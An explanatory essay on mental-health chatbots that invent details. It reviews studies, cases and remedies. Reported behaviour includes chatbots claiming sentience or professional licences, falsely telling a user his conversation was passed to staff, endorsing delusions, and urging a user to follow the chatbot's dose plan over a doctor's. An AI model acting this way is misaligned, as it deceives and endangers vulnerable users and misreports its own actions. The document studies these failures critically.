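Two of the characters eventually supported the user's wish to stop taking antidepressants and offered a personal plan for reducing the dose under the chatbot's supervision. This supervision didn't exist, since a chatbot can't examine anyone and can't detect withdrawal symptoms unless the user describes them. One of the two also encouraged the user to follow its advice instead of the doctor's. The user was a tester, so no patient was harmed, and five conversations are too few to estimate a rate.

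Hengesbach and Winters also warn that chatbots may falsely claim professional qualifications, which is the issue in Pennsylvania's case against the company behind Character.AI. A false licence does more damage than most inventions because it makes everything else the chatbot says more believable. A user who would question a stranger's plan for reducing a dose might accept the same plan from a chatbot that claims to be a psychiatrist.

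Chatbots have also promised human attention that never came. In 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had spent weeks believing that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical breakthrough. When Brooks realised that the breakthrough was false and wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT assured him that it had passed the conversation to OpenAI's staff for review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing this. ChatGPT had promised a review, not that a person would take over the conversation, but a user in danger who believed either promise could wait for help instead of looking for it.

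Brooks later sued OpenAI. NPR (2026) reports that his case is one of a group of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused mental-health crises and deaths. OpenAI has called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

Some American states have passed laws against the most serious of these claims. Two California laws took effect in January 2026. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and AB 489 bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. These laws cover false identities and credentials, but not an invented husband or a false account of what a boss was thinking.

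### Nineteen people who came to believe

A chatbot that claims to have feelings can lead a user to believe they have a real relationship with it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations showed signs of delusion. Where the model is known, most of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs it claimed or implied that it was. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

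The researchers developed 28 categories of message and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to apply them to the logs. They also labeled a sample of 20 messages per category themselves. For six categories, the table gives the share of the chatbot's messages in that category, averaged across users, and how many of the model's flags in the sample were confirmed by most human raters. The last column is a judgement based on the category definitions.

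| What the chatbot's message did | Share (%) | Flags confirmed | Agreement or invention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the user | 65.0 | 15 of 18 | Agreement |
| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5 | 4 of 13 | Both |
| Misrepresented the chatbot's abilities | 36.7 | 5 of 14 | Invention |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4 | 9 of 12 | Both, but mostly agreement |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21.2 | 13 of 14 | Invention, if the claim is false |
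| Claimed that others admire the user | 3.6 | 0 of 2 | Invention |

The shares can't be added together because a message can belong to several categories. Some are also much too high. If human raters confirmed only 5 in 14 of the flags for misrepresented abilities across all the logs, the true share would be about 13%, not 36.7%. The figure for sentience is more reliable and would fall only to about 20%. Agreement was therefore the most common behaviour in these logs, but the chatbot also often made false or doubtful claims about itself.

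The researchers describe other inventions in their summaries of individual cases. One user came to believe in a way of seeing the future after the chatbot explained physics incorrectly. The chatbot told another user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. In both cases the chatbot supplied part of the false belief rather than just agreeing with it.

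Claims of feeling often accompanied expressions of romance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become romantic.

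These figures come from an extreme group. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of ordinary users, who may also receive a lot of affirmation without becoming deluded.

### Who influenced whom?

If a user already believes that a chatbot is alive, its agreement might change nothing. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with the same 19 people's logs. They built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. Each of those messages adds some influence, which then fades:

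influence after t turns = β × 0.5^(t/h)

Here β is the initial strength of the influence, and h is its half-life, the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the influence falls by half. Strength is measured in log-odds, so each added unit multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The first two columns of numbers are the researchers' estimates, and the last is calculated from the formula.

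| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Left after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The model also fitted the logs much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence that the chatbot did more than echo what users already believed.

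The chatbot's influence on the user outlasts the user's influence on the chatbot, as Mehta and colleagues emphasise, but the table shows that both have nearly disappeared by the time the chatbot's becomes the larger. Only each side's influence on itself lasts. For the chatbot, this fits the theory that a language model treats its own earlier words as evidence, but much the same pattern would appear if the conversation stayed on one subject.

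The method shows that delusional messages from the chatbot help to predict later ones from the user, but it does not show that the chatbot's messages cause the user's. A bad night's sleep or a distressing event could affect the whole conversation. The language model that labeled each message also read the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. Labeling a sample of messages without their context would show how much the context affected the labels.

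### Is "I'm here for you" a false statement?

The conversations in those logs went far beyond ordinary comfort, but milder phrases can also suggest a relationship. *Being Kind Isn’t Always Being Safe* calls this "affective hallucination" and gives examples of its three forms: emotional enmeshment ("I know exactly how you feel"), an illusion of presence ("I'm here for you always") and fostering overdependence ("I'll be waiting").

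The prompts in its test, AHaBench, are based on Reddit posts about conditions such as depression and ADHD. The researchers rewrote the posts as messages to one listener and made some sound more dependent by adding lines such as "You are the only one I am leaning on." GPT-4o then scored each chatbot's reply from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a reference answer. A reply that scores 2 or lower counts as an affective hallucination.

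The researchers also built AHaPairs, a set of 5,000 further prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply, and used it for preference training. The table shows the percentage of replies with an affective hallucination under different methods.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41 | 74 | 8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 20 | 41 | 9 |
| Training to imitate good replies | 14 | 30 | 19 |
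| Preference training | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Preference training nearly eliminated these replies and changed scores on general knowledge, mathematics and science tests by less than two percentage points. Imitation helped two models but made Qwen worse. A larger model wasn't necessarily better, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen had a rate of 24%, three times that of the smallest version.

GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and graded the results, so the models might have learned to produce replies that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. Two psychiatrists who scored a sample of Llama's replies got similar results, which makes this somewhat less likely. They found affective hallucinations in 46% of replies before preference training and 2% afterwards, compared with GPT-4o's 46% and 1%.

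A low rate doesn't show that the replies comforted anyone. The preference scores rewarded neutrality more heavily than helpfulness, and the model answers can sound cold. In one example, a user who hates having brown eyes is told that expressing this "can be an important part of the reflective process".

AHaBench also doesn't establish that the phrases it penalises are false. "I'm here for you" can mean at least three things:

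- As a statement about availability, it is usually true, because the chatbot will answer at three in the morning.
- As a promise to stay, it is unreliable, because a company can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
- As a claim to care, it is false if language models have no feelings, which the researchers assume.

Many people would take it as a polite phrase, like "Sorry to bother you", rather than as any of these. The researchers acknowledge that their three dimensions "lack objective ground truth".

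"I'll be waiting" is false because a language model does nothing between messages. "I'm here for you" is harder to judge, and is better described as a phrase that could mislead some users. AHaBench doesn't measure how many users the phrase misleads, because it scores single replies without involving any users.

### When an invention becomes a memory

A user might eventually remember an invented detail as something that really happened. People partly reconstruct their memories each time they recall them, and they can add details they heard later or forget where a detail came from. A chatbot that discusses someone's past creates many opportunities for this, because it retells the user's own story in fluent and sympathetic language.

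Suppose a woman describes a childhood argument with her mother, and the chatbot replies that it must have hurt when her father stayed silent. She never mentioned her father and can't remember where he was, but the detail seems plausible, so she doesn't object. If the chatbot's memory system stores the detail, the chatbot may mention it again a month later, and by then it may feel familiar to her. Eventually she may include her father's silence when she tells the story herself.

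The invented details most likely to become false memories are those the user has no clear memory to contradict. A woman who lives alone might come to remember a look on her father's face, or that a friend had always been distant, but she won't come to remember a husband.

An experiment on eyewitnesses supports part of this argument. In 2024 Samantha Chan, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime, then questioned them in different ways. A language model asked one group some misleading questions and reinforced their wrong answers. That group formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and the number hadn't fallen a week later. But the researchers had set out to mislead the participants, and the memories were of a stranger's crime. People's memories of their own childhood might be harder to change, or easier if they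 are already vague.

Small told NPR that the more the chatbot emphasised certain claims, the more they felt as if they could be true. Her experience shows how repetition can affect belief, but coming to believe a story about past lives isn't the same as remembering one. To test memory directly, volunteers could describe an ordinary day to a chatbot that adds one small, harmless invention, then describe the same day to a person a month later.

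### Cases, trials and cause

A case is stronger evidence when the false detail clearly came from the chatbot. Small got the beach and the bookstore from a chatbot's messages, and Wongbandue got the address the same way. Without those messages, neither would have had those places to go to. The chatbot's role is harder to judge when a user develops a theory of consciousness over thousands of messages, because some people form such theories without a chatbot. Psychiatrists have long known patients to build new technologies, such as radio and television, into delusions that had other causes.

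OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week may be manic or psychotic, a figure that NPR could not verify. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the estimate doesn't measure how many got worse, or better, because of the chatbot.

There is also evidence that chatbots can help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot built on a language model. Their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. Random assignment makes the trial better evidence about cause than any of the cases or chat logs. But people on a waiting list get no attention, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot would do better than a friendly conversation or a good self-help book.

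The trial tested a chatbot trained on material based on good therapeutic practice, but most people use general-purpose chatbots. Hengesbach and Winters mention a study in which users of general-purpose chatbots reported better relationships and progress in healing from trauma and loss. The study relied on users' own accounts and had no comparison group, so its evidence has much the same weakness as the accounts of harm.

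A chatbot could help most of its users and still seriously harm a few, and an ordinary trial would probably miss the harm. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that believing an invented detail seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 100 chatbot users would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including at least one such person, and a trial would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance. Even then, the researchers would have to read the conversations to find out whether an invented detail was involved.

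## What reduces invented details, and at what cost?

Letting chatbots look things up lowered the hallucination rates of all nine models in *TEA-Bench* by 3 to 44 percentage points. The evidence for other remedies is less direct, because studies of clarifying questions, checks on drafts and developers' safeguards mostly measured something other than invented details, such as how often a model asks questions or whether it follows its instructions.

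### A clock, a map and 29 other tools

In this half of the experiment, each model could use any or none of 31 tools, which included maps, weather, news, Wikipedia, music, Reddit and a few utilities. Two of the tools returned the user's time and location, hidden facts taken directly from the scenario, much as a phone might supply them.

The table gives hallucination rates in percent. The last two columns show how many points tools added to a model's support score, an average of five ratings on a scale of 0 to 100.

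| Model | Rate without tools | Rate with tools | Support, users who want action | Support, users who want to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.41 | 7.16 | +2 | −1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 14.51 | 11.69 | +3 | −1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.76 | 12.45 | +2 | −3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.95 | 18.44 | +5 | +4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.60 | 34.03 | +8 | +1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 62.49 | 57.57 | +4 | −1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.92 | 21.01 | +11 | +11 |
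| Qwen-Plus | 68.81 | 34.89 | +12 | −2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.21 | 31.44 | +13 | +2 |

Gemini improved the most with access to tools, and the improvement didn't come from saying less. The share of its replies in which every fact had a source rose from 21% to 48%. For Qwen3-Next-80B, that share rose only from 23% to 29%, so access to tools doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well.

The models without tools may also have received the instructions to look things up, which could inflate these gains. The detector also accepts anything a tool returns, even if it is out of date, such as a listing for a clinic that closed last year.

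Tools helped less when users wanted to be heard than when they wanted action. Qwen3-235B's hallucination rate fell from 71% to 13% with users who wanted action, but only from 72% to 50% with those who wanted to be heard. Although every model's hallucination rate fell, five gave these users slightly worse support with tools, by margins small enough to be chance. Sui and colleagues suggest that weaker models pushed suggestions from their searches on people who weren't ready for them. For example, someone who can't face going home may not want a weather forecast.

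The instructions also barred the models from mentioning or implying that they were AI. A chatbot that follows them may stop inventing parks but still pose as a friend who knows the area.

### Learning to sound specific

Sui and colleagues also tried to teach good tool use by example. They collected TEA-Dialog, a set of 365 conversations with high support scores and no detected hallucinations. They fine-tuned two models on the conversations from 60 of the 81 scenarios and left the other 21 out of training. All the rates below are for models with tools.

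| Model | Before training, all scenarios | After, 60 familiar scenarios | After, 21 new scenarios | After, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.16 | 4.61 | 24.39 | 9.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.45 | 9.86 | 18.89 | 12.20 |

Training on clean examples therefore made the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, worse overall. Its result is unlikely to be due to the new scenarios being harder. The untrained models' rates are available only for all 81 scenarios together, but to score 24% on the new ones and still average 7.16%, the untrained Qwen3-8B would have needed a rate of about 1% on the other 60. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives about 10%, which is quite believable, so harder scenarios alone may explain its result.

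Qwen3-8B may have picked up the habit of giving specific details more easily than the habit of finding a source first. The average training conversation had nine messages and barely more than one tool result, so the model saw many specific replies and few searches. After training, it stated facts in 69% of its replies, up from 52%. It may have learned which searches to make in familiar scenarios but named places without searching in new ones, because the good examples included such details. Counting its searches in the new scenarios would test this.

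### Asking instead of assuming

A chatbot that doesn't know whether a user has a husband can ask. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do this. They took real requests to a commercial assistant and removed the goal, or the goal and some details. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points became "Help me work on this article". A simulated user had the full request and revealed a missing piece only when the model asked about it. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to at most 11% of the vague requests.

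The researchers then trained one of the seven, Qwen3.5-27B. At each point in a conversation, a stronger model proposed several questions and the simulated user answered them. Each question earned a score, roughly:

score = new details gained + expected quality of the final answer − cost of the extra turns

Training made the model more likely to ask the questions that scored best at that point. The table shows how often it asked, in percent.

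| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal missing | Goal and details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Trained to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The instruction made the model ask more often, but almost regardless of whether any information was missing. Training taught the model when to ask, but that skill carried over only partly to other material. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of ambiguous trivia questions. A support chatbot would probably need training on support conversations, with simulated users who sometimes refuse to answer.

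Lookups and questions can also interfere with each other. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 trivia questions, more than half of them ambiguous. The models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and they asked less when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages. Likewise, a chatbot that has just found three parks may not ask why home is the problem. The paper's title slightly overstates the models' ability to recognize ambiguity. Most could label ambiguous questions correctly when told to judge them, but many also called clear questions ambiguous.

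In counselling, questions can make a chatbot more engaging. *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the user's problem under six headings, such as what triggered it and how it affects daily life. The system leaves a heading blank if the user's words don't support an entry, then asks about the largest gaps. Twenty-seven people in South Korea each talked to this system, to plain GPT-4o and to a human counsellor. Questions made up 82% of the system's utterances, 26% of GPT-4o's and 83% of the counsellor's. On a scale from 0 to 2, participants' willingness to continue averaged 1.19 for the system, 0.33 for GPT-4o and 1.59 for the counsellor. The study didn't count invented details, but allowing blank headings is a sensible way to guard against them.

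Questions can also wear people out. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a technology company discussed a stressful situation with a chatbot that worked through 11 questions and gave no advice. Average stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale, but the study had no comparison group. One participant disliked being asked things they had already answered, and another said that explaining the situation again made them relive it. Others wanted more questions, so no fixed number will suit everyone.

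One of the employees complained that the chatbot assumed everyone involved was reasonable and cooperative, when the other team had shown it was neither. Questions can also contain assumptions, as in "Have you told your husband?"

Two sets of guidelines suggest ways to limit the burden of clarifying questions. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) defines clarification as one brief, gentle question on a single point. Some of the test rules in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) require a question about the client's situation before any advice, unless the client has asked for advice. Another rule stops requiring questions once the client has had enough of them.

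The inventive reply to "I had a terrible day at work and I can't face going home" was:

> "That sounds exhausting. After **another row with your manager**, walking in to **your husband and the kids** must feel like a second shift."

As a question, it could become:

> "That sounds exhausting. What feels hardest about going home tonight?"

And as a tentative guess:

> "That sounds exhausting. Maybe work took everything you had, and home feels like one more demand. Or is it something else?"

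Asking the question requires no assumption about who is at home. The guess shows more understanding and keeps the idea of a second shift, but it is only about how the user feels.

### Checking the draft before the user sees it

Another approach lets the model write freely and catches the inventions afterwards. Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*, did this for a GPT-4 chatbot that answers questions about schizophrenia from a patients' manual. The check has four steps:

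1. The chatbot drafts a reply and cites the part of the manual it used.
2. Three inexpensive checkers, all running on GPT-3.5, examine the draft. One compares it with the cited passage, one looks for claims without a source, and one checks the tone and whether the chatbot has slipped into another role, such as therapist.
3. If any of them objects, checkers running on GPT-4 review the draft and give reasons.
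4. If they reject it, another model rewrites it. The chatbot also receives a warning, to discourage the same mistake later.

The researchers had other chatbots try to lure this one into giving advice outside the manual. Human raters then scored its replies from 0 to 4. With the checks, 29 of 36 replies scored at least 3, compared with 3 of 36 without them. These scores measure how candid the chatbot was more than whether its advice was true, because unsupported advice earned full marks if the chatbot admitted that the manual didn't support it and told the user to verify it. On ten ordinary questions, the checkers objected twice, and most raters agreed with both objections.

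Seven of the 36 replies still fell short, and a checker for invented details would also make mistakes. The detector in *TEA-Bench* caught 76% of bad replies and wrongly flagged 7% of good ones. If a filter with the same error rates screened 100 drafts, 45 of which contained invented details, it would stop about 34 of those 45 and about 4 of the other 55. Even if every stopped draft were rewritten successfully, about 11 drafts with invented details would still get through.

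Checking also takes time. Park and colleagues, whose system revises its own drafts, warn that many model calls can slow the replies. If each step took two seconds, a clean draft would reach the user after four seconds and a revised one after eight. Most chatbots display words as they produce them, but one with a checker has to hold back the whole reply until the check is over. A few seconds hardly matter in a lesson about schizophrenia, but they may feel longer to someone who has just written that they want to die.

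### Rewarding "I don't know"

It would be cheaper if the model didn't invent details in the first place. Developers could adapt Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers. During training, an automatic grader would compare each reply with the conversation and penalise details the user never gave.

In the earlier example, where human raters noticed one invention in four, the penalty had to exceed four points for inventing details to lower the model's score on average. A grader that catches 76% of inventions would reduce that threshold to about 1.3 points. However, the model may learn to invent details the grader misses, such as relatives instead of parks.

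No published experiment seems to have trained a support chatbot in this way. The closest evidence is from related problems. Preference training taught a model to hedge or ask about ambiguous words, and the AHaPairs training nearly eliminated claims of presence such as "I'll be waiting". Zhang and colleagues reward final answers that cover what the user wanted and penalise unsupported assumptions, which is close to what a support chatbot needs. Keeping a warm tone for emotional messages might also help with clinical facts, but nobody has tested its effect on invented details.

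Waaler and colleagues first allowed their chatbot to state only what the manual supported, but found this too restrictive. They then let it go beyond the manual on uncontroversial matters, provided it said so. However, a chatbot can start making such admissions automatically.

### What developers report

Developers have published figures on sensitive conversations, but these cover failures other than invented details. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, and that safeguards in long conversations still needed strengthening. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental-health experts, led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

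The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives test results for the same update. Compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. Failures therefore fell by 89% and 61%, both outside the range of 65% to 80%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different measurements. OpenAI wrote the standard and reported the results for both. A reply could meet that standard and still include invented details, such as a husband the user doesn't have.

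Anthropic reports that sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, after training on material about such guidance. A model that sides with the user less readily may also be less likely to invent motives for an absent partner, for example by calling them a narcissist. This evidence is indirect, however, because Anthropic's figures measure agreement rather than invented details.

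Some measures use separate software to handle statements the model might get wrong. Anthropic uses automated systems to detect possible suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis resources. If a crisis line's number comes from a maintained list, the model can't get it wrong from memory. OpenAI has described notifying a person the user chooses in advance. With such a feature, the model could truthfully write "I've let someone know," but only after the software has sent the message.

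Outside tests would make these claims easier to judge. Axios reports that the research group Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

### Which remedy reaches which detail

The entries in this table are judgements about what each remedy could do if it worked well. The last column gives examples of what the chatbot could say.

| Kind of detail | Looking it up | Asking | Checking the draft | Admitting ignorance |
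|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's circumstances | Time, place and weather, but not family | Yes | Yes, against the conversation | "I don't know who's at home." |
| The shared history | Only in stored notes, which may be wrong | Yes, if the user remembers | Yes, as far as the notes are right | "I have no record of that." |
| Other people's motives and diagnoses | No | Only the user's side | Can flag them but not verify them | "I can't tell what your boss was thinking." |
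| The chatbot itself | No | No | Yes, against a list of what the product can do | "I can't contact anyone for you." |
| Clinical facts and sources of help | Yes | Only to learn the user's town or symptoms | Yes, against an approved source | "I'm not sure this number is current." |

Invented details about the chatbot itself should be the easiest to fix, because a company knows whether it employs counsellors, and the list of things its chatbot can do is short and the same for every user. Invented details about other people's motives are the hardest to fix, because the only reliable remedy is for the chatbot not to claim to know them.

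### What the user gives up

Most of these remedies need more information about the user. *TEA-Bench* instructs the model to find a stressed user's location and adds, "You don't need user permission before using a tool." This is harmless with simulated users, but a real person who can't face going home may be hiding from someone who would look for a record of where they are and what they said about home.

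Stored memories carry the same risk for longer. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) had fictional users reveal personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. Users could view about 20% fewer details than the services had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five services still revealed some details, including ones about health and self-harm. In a separate demonstration, Gemini wrote emails on a user's behalf that disclosed 31.9% of the stored details tested. The exact percentages are uncertain because the users were fictional and a language model judged the replies. But even one detail about self-harm leaked to an employer could harm a user more than an invented detail, such as a husband who doesn't exist.

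Asking the user for a detail is more open than looking it up silently, because the user can decline. But the user may still reveal more than the chatbot needs. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what a model may ask for, reviewing questions on sensitive subjects and giving users a clear way to refuse. A support chatbot could ask for a town instead of an address, and only when the user wants somewhere to go.

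A developer could avoid all these drawbacks by having the chatbot say almost nothing, but users may find it less helpful. A reply such as "That sounds really hard. I'm here to listen" requires no location, memory or checker, and would get a perfect hallucination score. But one employee who talked to the questions-only chatbot objected that "it goes nowhere". With tools, Qwen3-8B had the lowest hallucination rate of the nine models, but GPT-4o-mini had a higher support score (81 against 78) and a larger share of replies in which every fact had a source (63% against 47%).

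A low hallucination rate is therefore a poor target on its own. Also counting the replies that contain specific, grounded details would help developers tell whether a chatbot is accurate or just gives few details. The reply that invented a walk-in centre on Harbour Street at least addressed a real need for somewhere to go other than home. An honest reply can do that too: "If you'd like somewhere to sit for an hour, tell me which town you're in and I'll look for a place that's open."
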